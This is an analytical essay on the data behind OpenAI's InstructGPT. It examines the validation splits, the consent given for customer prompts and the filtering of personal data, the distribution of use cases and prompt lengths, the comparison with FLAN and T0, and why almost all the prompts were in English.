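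The choice between users and organisations matters here too. Two colleagues working on the same support bot might submit very similar prompts from different user accounts. Dividing by user ID could put one colleague's prompts in the training data and the other's in the test data, while dividing by organisation would keep them together. Ouyang and colleagues explain in the appendix that they wanted the validation set to contain different use cases from the training set. The organisation rule fits that aim better and appears in the appendices of both versions, so they probably used it.

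Customers in the training sets contributed five or six prompts each on average, while those in the corresponding validation sets contributed 28 to 32, a difference that neither version explains. As a result, the validation sets for the reward model and PPO contain only about 9% of the customers but roughly a third of the customer prompts.

The 515 customers in the reward model's validation set averaged 28 prompts each, while customers across the training and validation sets together averaged about 7.5. Chance can't account for this difference if OpenAI chose validation customers at random and applied the same limit of 200 prompts to every customer. Under those conditions, the average for 515 customers would very rarely exceed 13, even if the prompts were spread as unevenly as the limit allows.

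The following explanations for the gap are guesses. OpenAI filtered the training data for personal information, but that filter alone would have had to remove about four in every five prompts to cause the gap. A looser limit or less thorough removal of duplicates in the validation data could also have caused it. Or the researchers may have drawn prompts at random and then assigned everyone who had written one of them to the validation set, which would have favoured customers with many prompts.

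The gap matters because the researchers used validation prompts to choose models. They selected the final SFT model, and the versions of FLAN and T0 for their comparison, by how the reward model scored each candidate's responses to these prompts. These choices therefore reflected the needs of heavy Playground users more than the training data did.

The test set's 3,196 prompts came from about 1,770 customers, fewer than two each on average, so a handful of busy customers can't have determined the result that labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about 85% of the time. None of these customers' prompts were used in training, but the customers had all chosen to use an InstructGPT model. Ouyang and colleagues recognised that this probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so they also evaluated the models on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The results did not change significantly,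 although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse.

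## Consent and the removal of personal data

OpenAI told customers that it could use prompts sent to InstructGPT models to train future versions. This message appeared in an alert each time someone switched to one of these models in the Playground. OpenAI also posted a message to this effect in its Slack channel for developers when it launched the InstructGPT beta. In the arXiv version, Ouyang and colleagues describe this informed consent as easier to get in the Playground than in production.

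In production, customers' software sends the requests, so a pop-up alert would reach nobody, and OpenAI would have had to rely on each customer to pass the notice on to end users. The NeurIPS version describes an alert at every use of the API, which can't be literally true of these requests.

### What the notice covered

Informed consent usually means that people understand what will happen and freely agree to it. The alert gave customers information, but neither version of the paper mentions a button for agreeing or refusing, so continuing after the alert appeared may have counted as agreement. Customers who objected could go back to ordinary GPT-3, but they would lose the model that followed instructions.

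As Ouyang and colleagues describe it, the alert mentioned training but not that other people might read the prompts. OpenAI sent many of the prompts to labelers it had hired through Upwork and Scale AI, most of whom lived in the United States or Southeast Asia. A customer who pasted in a confidential draft may not have expected a contractor in another country to read it.

The alert appeared only when someone chose an InstructGPT model, so some people whose words OpenAI used would not have seen it. OpenAI tested its models partly on prompts that customers had written for ordinary GPT-3. It used those prompts for evaluation and not training, but labelers still had to read them. Labelers also wrote prompts based on ideas from people who had applied to join the API waitlist. OpenAI made these ideas anonymous first, but the paper doesn't mention telling the applicants about this use.

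The alert also could not reach people who appeared in someone else's prompt. One of the paper's sample prompts contains an email the customer has received, followed by notes for a reply. Another is a request for a summary of a conversation between a shopper and a customer assistant, including any complaints the shopper made. In a real case like these, the customer would have seen the alert, but the email's sender or the shopper would not have known that OpenAI had their words.

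Consent is less clear for CVs. One of the sample prompts for ordinary GPT-3 is a request to turn "my resume" into a profile. People can agree to the use of their own CVs, but a recruiter who pastes in an applicant's CV can't agree on the applicant's behalf. Even a person's own CV may include a former manager's name and phone number.

OpenAI could not have asked the people mentioned in customers' prompts for consent in advance, because it didn't know who they were until a customer submitted the prompt. Their main protection was therefore the removal of personally identifiable information (PII), such as a name with an address or a phone number.

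### Conflicting accounts of the PII filter

OpenAI's documents differ on how it removed PII and from which prompts:

| Document | What OpenAI did | Prompts covered |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv, main text | Filtered prompts for PII | Training split |
| arXiv, appendix | Filtered out prompts containing PII | Training split |
| NeurIPS, main text | Filtered prompts containing PII | No split named |
| Blog post | Human annotators removed PII from prompts | All prompts, before they entered the training set |

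The arXiv appendix describes removing the whole prompt if it contains personally identifiable information (PII). OpenAI's blog post describes something closer to redaction, in which an annotator removes the personal details and keeps the rest. Suppose a customer had typed, "Write a polite reply to Maria Keller of 14 Station Road, who says we charged her twice." Redaction would leave a request to reply politely to NAME of ADDRESS, who says we charged her twice, which OpenAI could still use for training, whereas dropping the prompt would leave nothing to train on.

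The accounts may describe the same procedure. Annotators could have read every prompt and thrown out those with PII, which a blog post might loosely describe as removing PII from the prompts. They could also have redacted the simple cases and dropped the difficult ones. The accounts are unlikely to refer to different data, because the API models and the research models used the same human feedback. The researchers made up the paper's sample prompts, so the placeholders in them, such as one for an email, aren't evidence of how PII was removed, even though they look like redactions.

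Dropping prompts changes the mix of tasks. Emails, CVs and chat transcripts are the likeliest to go, because they tend to contain names and contact details. If the filter drops a fraction *d_k* of the prompts of kind *k*, their share changes from *p_k* to

$$p_k' = \frac{p_k(1-d_k)}{\sum_j p_j(1-d_j)}$$

where the sum in the denominator runs over every kind of prompt. Here is an invented collection of 10,000 prompts, with a filter that finds all the PII:

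| Kind of prompt | Number | With PII | Left after dropping | Share before | Share after dropping | Share after redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails, CVs and chat transcripts | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 10% | 4.4% | 10% |
| Everything else | 9,000 | 270 | 8,730 | 90% | 95.6% | 90% |

Dropping prompts that contain personal data removes less than 9% of the collection but cuts the share of emails, CVs and transcripts by more than half, so the model would get less than half as much practice on them during PPO. The 400 that remain would also be unusual, since most real emails have a name at the top or bottom.

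Redaction leaves the shares unchanged but damages the text. A model trained on many texts with NAME in place of a real name may write NAME in its replies. In a redacted chat transcript, both speakers could get the same label, which would make it hard to summarise who complained about what. Annotators can avoid this by inventing a consistent false name for each person, but that takes longer. OpenAI hasn't published what its annotators put in place of the details they removed.

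The lengths of the prompts don't show which method OpenAI used to remove personal data. If OpenAI dropped many long prompts with pasted emails and CVs, the training prompts should be shorter than prompts the filter did not touch. PPO training prompts do average fewer tokens than PPO validation prompts (166 versus 186), but the test prompts, which the arXiv version doesn't describe as filtered either, average only 115. Differences between customers evidently affect length more than any filter did.

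### Who read the personal data

Human annotators who redact PII must read the details that OpenAI wants to protect, while software can find and drop the prompts with PII without anyone reading them. However, a person can recognise a misspelled name or an oddly written address that software might miss, so a manual check may leave less PII in the training data but expose more of it to the annotators.

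This trade-off matters most for the PPO prompts, which labelers had no other reason to read unless they were also in the reward-model set. If annotators removed PII from "all prompts", as OpenAI wrote in the blog post, people read the entire PPO set to protect the privacy of those who appeared in it. It is unclear whether these annotators were the contractors who labeled the data.

In the arXiv version, Ouyang and colleagues mention no filter for the validation or test data. They say the filter was meant to keep the models from learning "potentially sensitive customer details", which requires filtering only the training data. But labelers ranked responses to the 14,399 customer prompts in the reward model's validation set and judged responses to prompts in the test set. Unless OpenAI filtered these prompts too, the labelers may have seen names, addresses and phone numbers that customers had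 included in them. In the main text of the NeurIPS version, Ouyang and colleagues don't limit the filter to any split, so it may have covered all the data.

### How much a filter could miss

OpenAI published no method for finding PII, no error rate and no count of the prompts it removed or changed. Even a good filter would probably have missed some. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 5% of 31,144 prompts contained PII, which is about 1,557 prompts. A filter that caught 95% of those would leave about 78. Other assumptions give very different results:

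| Share of prompts with PII (hypothetical) | Prompts with PII | Left if the filter catches 95% | Left if it catches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 311 | 16 | 62 |
| 5% | 1,557 | 78 | 311 |
| 20% | 6,229 | 311 | 1,246 |

(If OpenAI dropped prompts, the published figure of 31,144 is the number left after filtering. Working backwards from it raises the 78 to about 82.)

The 78 prompts would come up in roughly 640 of the 256,000 rounds of PPO. The model would not necessarily learn the 78 people's addresses, because PPO rewards it for its responses and does not train it to reproduce the prompts. It is more likely to learn a personal detail that also appears in the response, such as a name in a reply to an email. Supervised fine-tuning carries a more direct risk, because the model learns to imitate the labeler's answer word for word, including any name the labeler copied from the prompt. OpenAI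 has not reported testing whether InstructGPT could repeat personal details from its training prompts.

### Personal details in later chat logs

The InstructGPT prompts are not public, but researchers have measured personal disclosures in later collections. In *Trust No Bot* (2024), Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues studied WildChat, a public dataset of one million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. WildChat's users received free access to a chatbot in return for permission to share their conversations. For the main analysis, Mireshghallah and colleagues ran Microsoft Azure's detector of personally identifiable information (PII) on a sample of 5,000 English conversations, with no more than one from each IP address.

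The detector found some form of PII in over 70% of the queries, even though WildChat's creators had already tried to remove it with another Microsoft tool, Presidio. This figure uses a broad definition of PII, and most of the detected items were names of people and organisations, including names in stories that may have been fictional. Email and physical addresses were among the rarest kinds, but when the researchers checked these by hand, almost all the labels were correct and many of the addresses belonged to real people.

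If OpenAI had dropped every prompt containing a name, it might have lost much of its data, and it would have lost many requests for fiction. One of its sample prompts begins "Johnathan Silver goes to the market every day". A detector would probably flag the name, though the text is almost certainly the opening of a story. OpenAI presumably used a narrower definition of PII or had people judge which names were real. Mireshghallah and colleagues point out that this is very difficult to judge because someone can put an acquaintance's real name into an invented story.

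PII also appeared in less expected places, including 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code. In one example, a comment at the top of the code contained a programmer's full name and work email address. Users also disclosed details about third parties. One asked for help with a recommendation letter and included the student's score in a course. Another pasted a business email about a named man who had "agreed to 1.75 instead of 2.00" (the researchers changed the names before publishing). WildChat's users had accepted an agreement about sharing their conversations, but that agreement could not cover the student or the man in the email.

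The researchers also tried to count how often users quoted emails and messages, which would have been the most useful figure for judging the effect on third parties. They used GPT-4 to label the conversations by topic and checked 20 of its positive labels for each topic by hand. They dropped the count of quoted emails and messages because fewer than 70% of those labels were right. They still report that requests for help with writing messages often included private emails and texts copied word for word, especially about work and money.

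The study also found flaws in automatic filters. Presidio, which relies on rules, often missed PII, particularly when users had not formatted it in a standard way. The Azure detector made so many mistakes with passport numbers that the researchers dropped the category, although it had correctly flagged one. None of the items it labeled as international bank account numbers were bank account numbers. Most were access tokens for online services, which are also risky to reveal.

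Almost 15% of the queries touched on a sensitive topic outside the usual PII categories, such as sexual preferences or drug use. A question about how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk contains no name or address, so a PII filter would keep it. Such a prompt may be harmless if nobody can link it to its author. The risk is greater when a company stores it with an account ID, as OpenAI must have done at some point to limit the number of prompts per customer.

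These rates can't simply be applied to InstructGPT. WildChat required no account, and Mireshghallah and colleagues suspect that some people used it to hide sensitive or forbidden requests from OpenAI. API customers in 2021 had OpenAI accounts and had to follow its content rules, so they probably disclosed less about sex and drugs. Developers testing a prototype may also have used invented names. But many customers were building tools for business writing, and the easiest way to test an email assistant is to paste in a real email.

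### OpenAI's later rules on customer data

Since 1 March 2023, OpenAI has not trained on data sent to the API unless the customer explicitly opts in, according to *Your data*, its page for developers. *Data privacy and GPT3 fine-tuning*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, reproduces the original announcement of this change, which also said that OpenAI would generally keep API data for no more than 30 days to monitor for abuse. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explained the change to CNBC by saying, "Customers clearly want us not to train on their data", as Search Engine Journal reported.

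McKay explains in *OpenAI Clarifies its Data Privacy Practices for API Users* that OpenAI could have used anything submitted through the API before March 2023 for training. The InstructGPT researchers took customer prompts only from the Playground. The new rule also covers the Playground, so alerting customers there about training would not be enough today. They would first have to choose to share their data.

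OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated on 13 March 2026, states that OpenAI may train on content from its services for individuals, including ChatGPT, unless the user opts out. Opting out applies only to new conversations. Users can also choose a Temporary Chat, which OpenAI does not use for training. By default, OpenAI does not train on data from business versions of ChatGPT or the API, although API customers can still share data, for example by giving feedback in the Playground.

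All these settings leave the decision to the account holder. If someone pastes a colleague's email into ChatGPT without opting out, OpenAI may train on it, and the colleague has no setting to change. OpenAI's *Privacy policy* (2023) excluded content that the company processed for API customers and left its use to the agreements with those customers. Someone whose email was pasted into an API prompt would not normally be a party to such an agreement.

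These people therefore still depend on OpenAI to remove their details. In 2022 the company wrote that annotators removed personally identifiable information from every prompt before it entered the training set. On its 2026 page, it says only that it takes steps "to reduce the amount of personal information" in its training datasets.

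## What the customers asked for

Customers most often asked early InstructGPT models to write something. Labelers sorted the customers' prompts into ten use-case categories, and the largest, generation, made up 45.6% of the total. Ouyang and colleagues illustrated each category with invented sample prompts but did not publish definitions.

### Ten kinds of request

The descriptions in the third column are inferences from the samples.

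| Use case | Share | What the customer wants | Invented sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6% | A new piece of text | A short story about a bear who befriends a seal at the beach |
| Open QA | 12.4% | An answer from the model's general knowledge | "Who built the statue of liberty?" |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | A list of ideas | Five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career |
| Chat | 8.4% | The next line of a conversation | A conversation with Marv, a chatbot that answers reluctantly and sarcastically |
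| Rewrite | 6.6% | A new version of a text in the prompt | A very formal text, to be made more light-hearted |
| Summarization | 4.2% | A shorter version of a text in the prompt | A summary for a second-grade student |
| Classification | 3.5% | A label or rating for a text in the prompt | A rating from 1 to 10 of how sarcastic someone is being |
| Other | 3.5% | Something that fits no other category, or is unclear | "start with where" |
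| Closed QA | 2.6% | An answer based on material in the prompt | The moral of a short story |
| Extract | 1.9% | Particular items from a text in the prompt | All the course titles in a table |

These shares describe the customers' prompts in the reward-model data. Ouyang and colleagues say the categories had a similar distribution in the PPO data, but they give no figures. They also do not explain how they sorted the PPO prompts, which needed no labels for training. If the shares were identical, about 14,200 of the 31,144 PPO prompts would be for generation and about 590 for extraction. Roughly 117,000 of the model's 256,000 training rounds would then have used generation prompts, and fewer than 5,000 would have used extraction prompts.

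No similar breakdown exists for the SFT data, where labelers wrote most of the prompts. The answers the model first learned to imitate may therefore have covered a very different mix of tasks.

The categories overlap. Requests to translate a sentence into Spanish and to turn the summary of a Broadway play into the outline of a commercial both appear under rewriting. But a request for rap lyrics about the topics in a news article appears under generation, although it also starts from a text in the prompt. Two labelers could reasonably have put such prompts in different categories, and OpenAI did not report how often they agreed. Small differences, such as 4.2% for summarization against 3.5% for classification, are therefore weak evidence that customers asked for one more often than the other.

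Generation is also such a broad category that readers can tell little from its 45.6% share about what customers were writing. Its samples include an advertisement, a reply to an email, the opening of an article about cover letters and the bear story. The share could be the same whether most generation prompts asked for advertisements or short stories, but the model would be trained on quite different kinds of writing.

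### Short questions and long documents

Ouyang and colleagues also published prompt lengths for each category, in tokens:

| Use case | Shortest quarter, up to | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open QA | 10 | 18 | 89 |
| Brainstorming | 17 | 36 | 83 |
| Generation | 20 | 52 | 130 |
| Other | 20 | 72 | 180 |
| Rewrite | 52 | 99 | 183 |
| Classification | 68 | 124 | 223 |
| Extract | 74 | 149 | 304 |
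| Closed QA | 68 | 166 | 325 |
| Chat | 119 | 240 | 386 |
| Summarization | 136 | 284 | 424 |

(The prompts in this table number 47,983, which does not match the size of the reward-model data with or without the labelers' prompts. Shares calculated from its counts still come within 0.7 percentage points of the published ones.)

Half of the generation prompts had 52 tokens or fewer, about enough for two or three sentences. A customer who asks for a story in so few words leaves the characters, tone and ending to the model. Labelers had to decide which of several different stories was best without knowing what the customer had hoped for. The median summarization prompt was more than five times as long because it had to include the text to be summarized. Labelers could also check responses against that text.

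The mean prompt length is well above the median in every category because a minority of prompts were very long. Some open questions, for instance, came with many worked examples. One sample begins with instructions for a "highly intelligent question answering bot" and an answered question about life expectancy, followed by the question the customer wants answered.

Chat and summarization together made up about 12% of the prompts in the length table but almost 29% of the text. PPO counts each prompt equally regardless of length, so their longer prompts did not give them more weight.

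### Constraints, advice and sensitive subjects

Labelers recorded other features of the prompts too. The following rates come from different parts of the data, and a dash means that Ouyang and colleagues published no figure:

| Feature of the prompt | SFT training | Reward-model training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit constraints, other than safety ones | 25.6% | 26.3% | – |
| Explicit safety constraints | 0.3% | 0.4% | – |
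| Closed domain | 27.4% | 19.4% | 11.8% |
| Continuation style | 17.9% | 15.5% | – |
| Asks for opinionated content | 8.6% | 7.7% | 11.2% |
| Sensitive content | 0.9% | 6.9% | – |
| Asks for advice | – | – | 3.9% |
| Asks for a moral judgement | 0.3% | 1.1% | 0.8% |

OpenAI changed the list of features during the project, so labelers did not check every prompt for every feature. The two training columns also include prompts that labelers wrote themselves.

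More than a quarter of the reward-model training prompts included an explicit constraint, meaning a condition that the answer must meet, such as a limit of two paragraphs. Closed-domain tasks, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, as in a summary, were less common in the test set than in the training sets. This is consistent with the test set's shorter prompts.

Only 3.9% of the test prompts asked for advice, and 0.8% asked for a moral judgement. Advice isn't one of the ten use cases, and a request for it could fall under several of them. For example, the sample prompt about regaining enthusiasm for a career is classed as brainstorming, though most people would call the answer advice. The use-case shares alone therefore don't show how rarely customers asked the model about personal decisions.

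If the published rates are accurate, sensitive prompts came almost entirely from customers. Labelers wrote 89% of the SFT training prompts and 20% of the reward-model training prompts. Sensitive prompts made up 0.9% of the SFT set and 6.9% of the reward-model set. A rate of about 8.6% among customers' prompts and practically zero among labelers' would roughly produce both figures, assuming each group's rate was the same in both datasets. Training would then have included very few sensitive requests while the model was learning to imitate labelers' answers, and many more in the later stages.

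### The missing trick questions

Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT answered the question about eating socks as if it made sense because prompts with false premises were rare. None of the published features covers false premises, so there is no count to check this against. The suspicion is plausible, because customers who were building an advertising tool or wanted a reading list had little reason to ask a question that makes no sense.

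A few customers may have asked questions with false premises anyway. The sample question-answering bot is instructed to answer "Unknown" to nonsense and trickery, so its imagined author expected some trick questions. But a bot that answers "Unknown" doesn't explain what is wrong with the question. In its instructions for the final evaluations, OpenAI told labelers that a good response to "Why did Hillary Clinton go to jail?" would refute the premise. OpenAI therefore had a standard for these questions by the end of the project, but labelers could apply it during training only when a prompt included such a question.

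InstructGPT also did worse on instructions with several constraints, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France, even though prompts with explicit constraints were common. Perhaps most of those prompts had only one constraint. Ouyang and colleagues did not report how many had several, so the model may have been trained on too few examples, but it is just as possible that it was trained on plenty and still did poorly.

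### How the model shaped the requests

The figures above describe what customers asked of the early InstructGPT models. They had asked GPT-3 for many of the same things in a different way, as the invented samples for the two kinds of model show:

| Task | Sample for GPT-3 | Sample for InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize a text for a child | A parent's account of a second grader asking what a passage means, the passage, and the start of the parent's explanation | An instruction to summarize the text for a second-grade student |
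| Pick out items from a text | The text, followed by the heading "Keywords" | An instruction to extract all the place names from an article |
| Rewrite a text | An ungrammatical sentence and its correction, then another ungrammatical sentence | An instruction to make a formal text more light-hearted |

The customers in the first GPT-3 sample and the InstructGPT sample both want a simple summary. The GPT-3 customer has to invent a scene in which the summary would naturally come next, while the InstructGPT customer can just ask for it. Only the InstructGPT prompt helps train the next model to follow instructions.

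The difference is one of degree, since the samples for GPT-3 include some plain instructions, such as "Name some rare gems", and the samples for InstructGPT include unfinished texts for the model to continue. If we assume again that each group behaved the same way in both training sets, the rates for the two sets suggest that about 15% of customers' prompts to InstructGPT models were still in continuation style. The samples show a change in wording, but it is unclear whether customers also asked for different kinds of task, because OpenAI did not publish use-case shares for GPT-3 prompts.

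Later research on image generators supports the idea that people adapt their prompts to the model they are using. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) gave 1,893 people a target image and at least ten attempts to reproduce it by writing prompts. They randomly assigned each person to OpenAI's DALL-E 2, the more capable DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 rewrote the prompts first. Participants did not know which model they had.

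People using DALL-E 3 produced closer copies than those using DALL-E 2. To find out why, the researchers also ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3. Let *Q(m, x)* be the average similarity to the target when model *m* receives prompts *x*. With *m₁* and *x₁* for DALL-E 2 and its users' prompts, and *m₂* and *x₂* for DALL-E 3 and its users' prompts, the gain splits into two parts:

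$$Q(m_2,x_2)-Q(m_1,x_1)=\underbrace{Q(m_2,x_1)-Q(m_1,x_1)}_{\text{better model, old prompts}}+\underbrace{Q(m_2,x_2)-Q(m_2,x_1)}_{\text{better model, new prompts}}$$

Giving the old prompts to the better model produced 51% of the gain, and changing the prompts produced the other 49%. Jahani and colleagues found that people adapted through trial and error, and that those with little skill did so as well as experts. Automatically rewriting the prompts wiped out 58% of the improvement from DALL-E 3.

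This experiment shows that people can adapt within 25 minutes, even when nobody has told them what the model can do, and API customers had months to do so. But the participants all had a fixed target and a cash bonus to aim for, so they could change only how they asked. A customer whose request failed could also give up and ask for something else.

People may also drift towards wording that a particular model handles well. *Human Learning by Model Feedback* (2023) compared the prompts that people wrote early and late in a series of attempts with the image generator Midjourney. The later prompts contained more "magic words", which add nothing to the content of the picture but seem to improve the result. The later wording was also easier for a language model to predict, though the paper notes that this may be partly because the prompts got longer. It offers adaptation to the model as one possible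 explanation among others.

The prompts OpenAI's customers sent reflect what the early InstructGPT models could handle, and OpenAI then trained those models' successors on them. If customers give up on requests that fail, those kinds of requests become rarer in the data, just as prompts containing personal data do when a filter removes them.

Suppose customers want stories and legal summaries equally often, but the model writes poor summaries, so they request 90% of the stories they want and only 30% of the summaries. Legal summaries then make up 25% of the prompts (0.15/(0.45 + 0.15)) instead of 50%. The next model trains on a smaller share of summaries than customers would like, and may also write poor ones.

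Tasks that the model did badly could also be overrepresented, because people using the Playground often reword a prompt when the response disappoints them. Such a task may produce five prompts where an easy one produces one. OpenAI removed duplicates, which would have caught some of these attempts but not those with substantially different wording. It is impossible to say which effect was larger without data on what customers gave up on and what they retried.

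### Testing InstructGPT on prompts for GPT-3

OpenAI's researchers tried in two ways to correct for the disadvantage that GPT-3 had on prompts written for InstructGPT.

OpenAI's researchers first tried to improve GPT-3's answers to the InstructGPT prompts by putting a fixed text with worked examples in front of each one. Two of them competed to write the text, each experimenting with GPT-3 for an hour and submitting his two best attempts. They picked the winner using the reward model's scores. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 with this text 71% of the time, compared with 85% without it. Some of InstructGPT's lead over plain GPT-3 therefore came from the form of the prompts, but most of it remained after an hour's work by people who knew the model well.

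The researchers also tested the models on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. This resembles the middle step in the image experiment, where the better model receives the old prompts. Labelers compared each model's responses with those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, the baseline because its performance was near the middle. The researchers left out GPT-3 with the extra text because customers had already designed these prompts to work well with GPT-3.

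The results barely changed, so InstructGPT's advantage did not depend on customers phrasing their requests as instructions. The test is weaker evidence that the advantage did not depend on the choice of tasks, because OpenAI's API customers also wrote the GPT-3 prompts and probably wanted many of the same things.

### The comparison with academic tasks

OpenAI also trained models on prompts from a different source, the FLAN and T0 collections. Researchers had built both by adding instructions in ordinary language to existing datasets for tasks such as classification, question answering and translation. The version of T0 that OpenAI used had 96 million examples, so OpenAI cut it to a million before training to make it comparable with FLAN's 1.2 million. The FLAN model's scores from the reward model stopped rising after about 400,000 examples, so a lack of training is unlikely to explain its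 results.

On customers' prompts, the models trained on FLAN and T0 did better than plain GPT-3 and about as well as GPT-3 with the extra text. When labelers compared them directly with the largest InstructGPT, they preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 ± 4% of the time and to the T0 model 79 ± 4% of the time. (The margins are 95% confidence intervals.)

The FLAN and T0 models learned only by imitating example answers, while InstructGPT was also trained with a reward model and PPO. The SFT model is a fairer comparison because it too learned only by imitation. Ouyang and colleagues describe the FLAN and T0 models as "slightly worse" than the SFT model, but labelers preferred them to it only 29.8% and 26.8% of the time. This large gap suggests that much of InstructGPT's lead over them existed before PPO.

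Ouyang and colleagues offer two explanations for InstructGPT's lead. The first is that customers wanted a different mix of tasks. Classification and question answering, which academic collections favour, made up only about 18% of their requests, while generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. The second is that an academic collection can't easily cover the range of things real users type, even within one kind of task. The NeurIPS version gives a shorter account, which omits the head-to-head results and mentions only briefly that the public collections lack diversity.

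The mix of tasks can't easily account for the whole lead. If the test prompts had the same mix as the reward-model data, and InstructGPT and the FLAN model were equally good at everything except generation and brainstorming, InstructGPT would win half of the comparisons on the other 43% of prompts, or about 22% of the total. To reach 78% overall, it would have to win nearly every comparison on generation and brainstorming, and even to reach 74%, the bottom of the margin of error, it would have to win 92% of them. Labelers preferred it to plain GPT-3 only 85% of the time, so it probably beat the FLAN model on other tasks as well. More varied prompts could explain this, but so could the answers that OpenAI's labelers wrote. Results by category would have helped to separate these causes, but OpenAI did not publish them.

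*The Shifted and The Overlooked* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) later supported the view that academic tasks differ from what people want. (Its lead author is Siru Ouyang, not Long Ouyang, who led the work on InstructGPT.) The paper compared a large collection of real requests to GPT models with the tasks in academic benchmarks and found a significant gap. For example, users often asked for help with design and planning, which benchmarks largely neglected or treated differently. OpenAI's early customers were therefore not unusual in wanting things that academic collections lacked, although the wider public's requests also differed from theirs.

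The comparison still favoured InstructGPT because the test prompts came from the same customer population as its training prompts. None of the test customers had contributed training prompts, but they had come through the same waitlist and used the same Playground. The models trained on FLAN and T0 had not been trained on this population's requests. The result shows that training on a sample of customers' prompts prepared a model well for serving similar customers, which was what OpenAI needed commercially, but not that InstructGPT was better at following instructions in general.

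A test on academic tasks might have reversed the result, since InstructGPT did worse than even plain GPT-3 on some of them. The researchers did not report how FLAN and T0 performed on those tests. They acknowledged that academic tasks are also instructions a model should follow, and suggested that training on both kinds of data would produce the most broadly capable model.

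## Why almost all the prompts were in English

OpenAI's prompts covered a wide range of tasks, but almost all were in English. Ouyang and colleagues ran the language-detection program langid.py on all of the roughly 110,000 instructions in the dataset, and it labeled around 96% of them as English. They suspected that the program had made mistakes and estimated that the true share might be 99% or higher.

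### Estimating the share of English

The 110,000 items seem to include prompts written by labelers, since the training and validation sets for the three stages add up to 112,801 items and labelers wrote almost 23,000 of them. Ouyang and colleagues did not publish separate language figures for customers. But even if customers wrote every item that langid.py labeled as a language other than English, about 95% of their items would still have been labeled English.

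A fairly small error rate could account for the difference between 96% and 99%, because there were so many English items to misread. Let *t* be the true share of English and *e* the fraction of English items that the program labels as another language. If it never makes the opposite mistake, it reports a share of *t*(1 − *e*). With *t* = 0.99 and *e* = 0.03, that comes to 0.99 × 0.97, or about 96%. Other error rates would imply other true shares:

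| English items misread | True share of English | Items really in other languages, out of 110,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96% | 4,400 |
| 1% | 97% | 3,300 |
| 2% | 98% | 2,200 |
| 3% | 99% | 1,100 |
| 4% | 100% | 0 |

At an error rate of 3%, the program would label about 4,400 items as foreign, and three quarters of them would actually be English.

An error rate of 3% is believable for prompts like these. The program looks for short sequences of bytes that are typical of each language, so a short text gives it little evidence. In an example from its documentation, PyPI's *langid.py readme*, the program gives "I do not speak english" a probability of only 0.57 of being English. A quarter of the PPO training prompts had 19 tokens or fewer, and some prompts consisted largely of code, names or tables. *Language Detection in Python*, a comparison of such programs, lists an accuracy of 91.3% for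 langid.py, but this figure appears to cover many languages, so it can't be used to work out the error rate for English. Ouyang and colleagues measured the 96% figure with the program, but they do not explain how they arrived at their estimate of 99% or mention checking a sample by hand.

The program also gives each item a single label, although a prompt can contain two languages. One of the paper's sample prompts is an instruction in English to translate an English sentence into Spanish, which would count as English even though the answer is in Spanish.

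### The languages in the data

Ouyang and colleagues report "at least 20 other languages" but name 36, from Spanish, French and German to Greek, Albanian and Tibetan. They may have said 20 because they doubted some of the program's labels. They don't give counts for individual languages. If the non-English prompts were split evenly, each of the 36 would have about 120 on the higher estimate and about 30 on the lower one. The real split was surely uneven, so some languages probably had only a handful.

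During PPO, the model would have had little practice in any language other than English. If 1% of the PPO training prompts were in other languages, that would be about 310 prompts, used in roughly 2,600 of the 256,000 training rounds.

Hindi, Bengali, Urdu and Persian are missing from the list, although each has many millions of speakers. According to its documentation, langid.py can recognise all four, so a gap in the program's coverage doesn't explain their absence. Bengali's absence is especially surprising because several of the labelers were Bangladeshi. A few prompts in these languages may still have been in the data under the wrong label, for example if someone typed Hindi in Latin letters.

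The list includes Tibetan, which is not one of the program's 97 languages, so the researchers must have used something besides the program's labels, such as a second program or their own reading of some prompts.

### Likely causes

When OpenAI launched the API in June 2020, it presented it as a product for "almost any English language task", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). The suggested uses included translation, but a developer who wanted a chatbot for Turkish shoppers had little reason to think the product was meant for them.

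Restricted access probably made the skew towards English worse. The waitlist and its bias towards OpenAI employees' networks are documented, but their effect on language is an inference, because OpenAI has not published which languages its applicants spoke. A person's country, whether or not OpenAI supported it, also doesn't determine the language of their prompts. A German developer might well have written to an American company's model in English.

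People who tried another language may have found that English worked better. OpenAI said in its blog post that it had trained InstructGPT to follow instructions in English, and the earlier versions that customers used had learned from tasks written by mostly English-speaking labelers. A customer who wrote in Swedish and got an English reply could easily have switched to English for the next request, leaving less Swedish in the next model's training data. This explanation is plausible but undocumented, since Ouyang and colleagues describe how the finished model handled other languages but not how the earlier versions did.

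As with code, some prompts in other languages may be missing because labelers skipped those they lacked the expertise to judge. For simple instructions, though, labelers sometimes used a translation service. A translation can show whether a response is on topic, but it is a poor way to judge whether the response reads naturally in the original language.

Labelers skipping prompts can't be the main cause of the skew, because the PPO prompts needed no labels. Even if all of the roughly 4,500 items that langid.py labeled as non-English were among the 47,329 prompts in the PPO training and validation sets, it would still have labeled more than 90% of those prompts as English. Customers must therefore have written mostly in English. Skipping may have mattered more for the reward model, which would have seen few rankings of responses in other languages and then had to score such responses during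 PPO.

### How InstructGPT handled other languages

The paper includes two requests, one in French and one in Swedish, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. Given the French request, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 produced three more writing exercises in French, while InstructGPT wrote the story in French. Given the Swedish request, GPT-3 again produced more exercises and questions in Swedish. InstructGPT wrote a story about the frog, but in English, and twice used the Swedish word "groda" for the frog.

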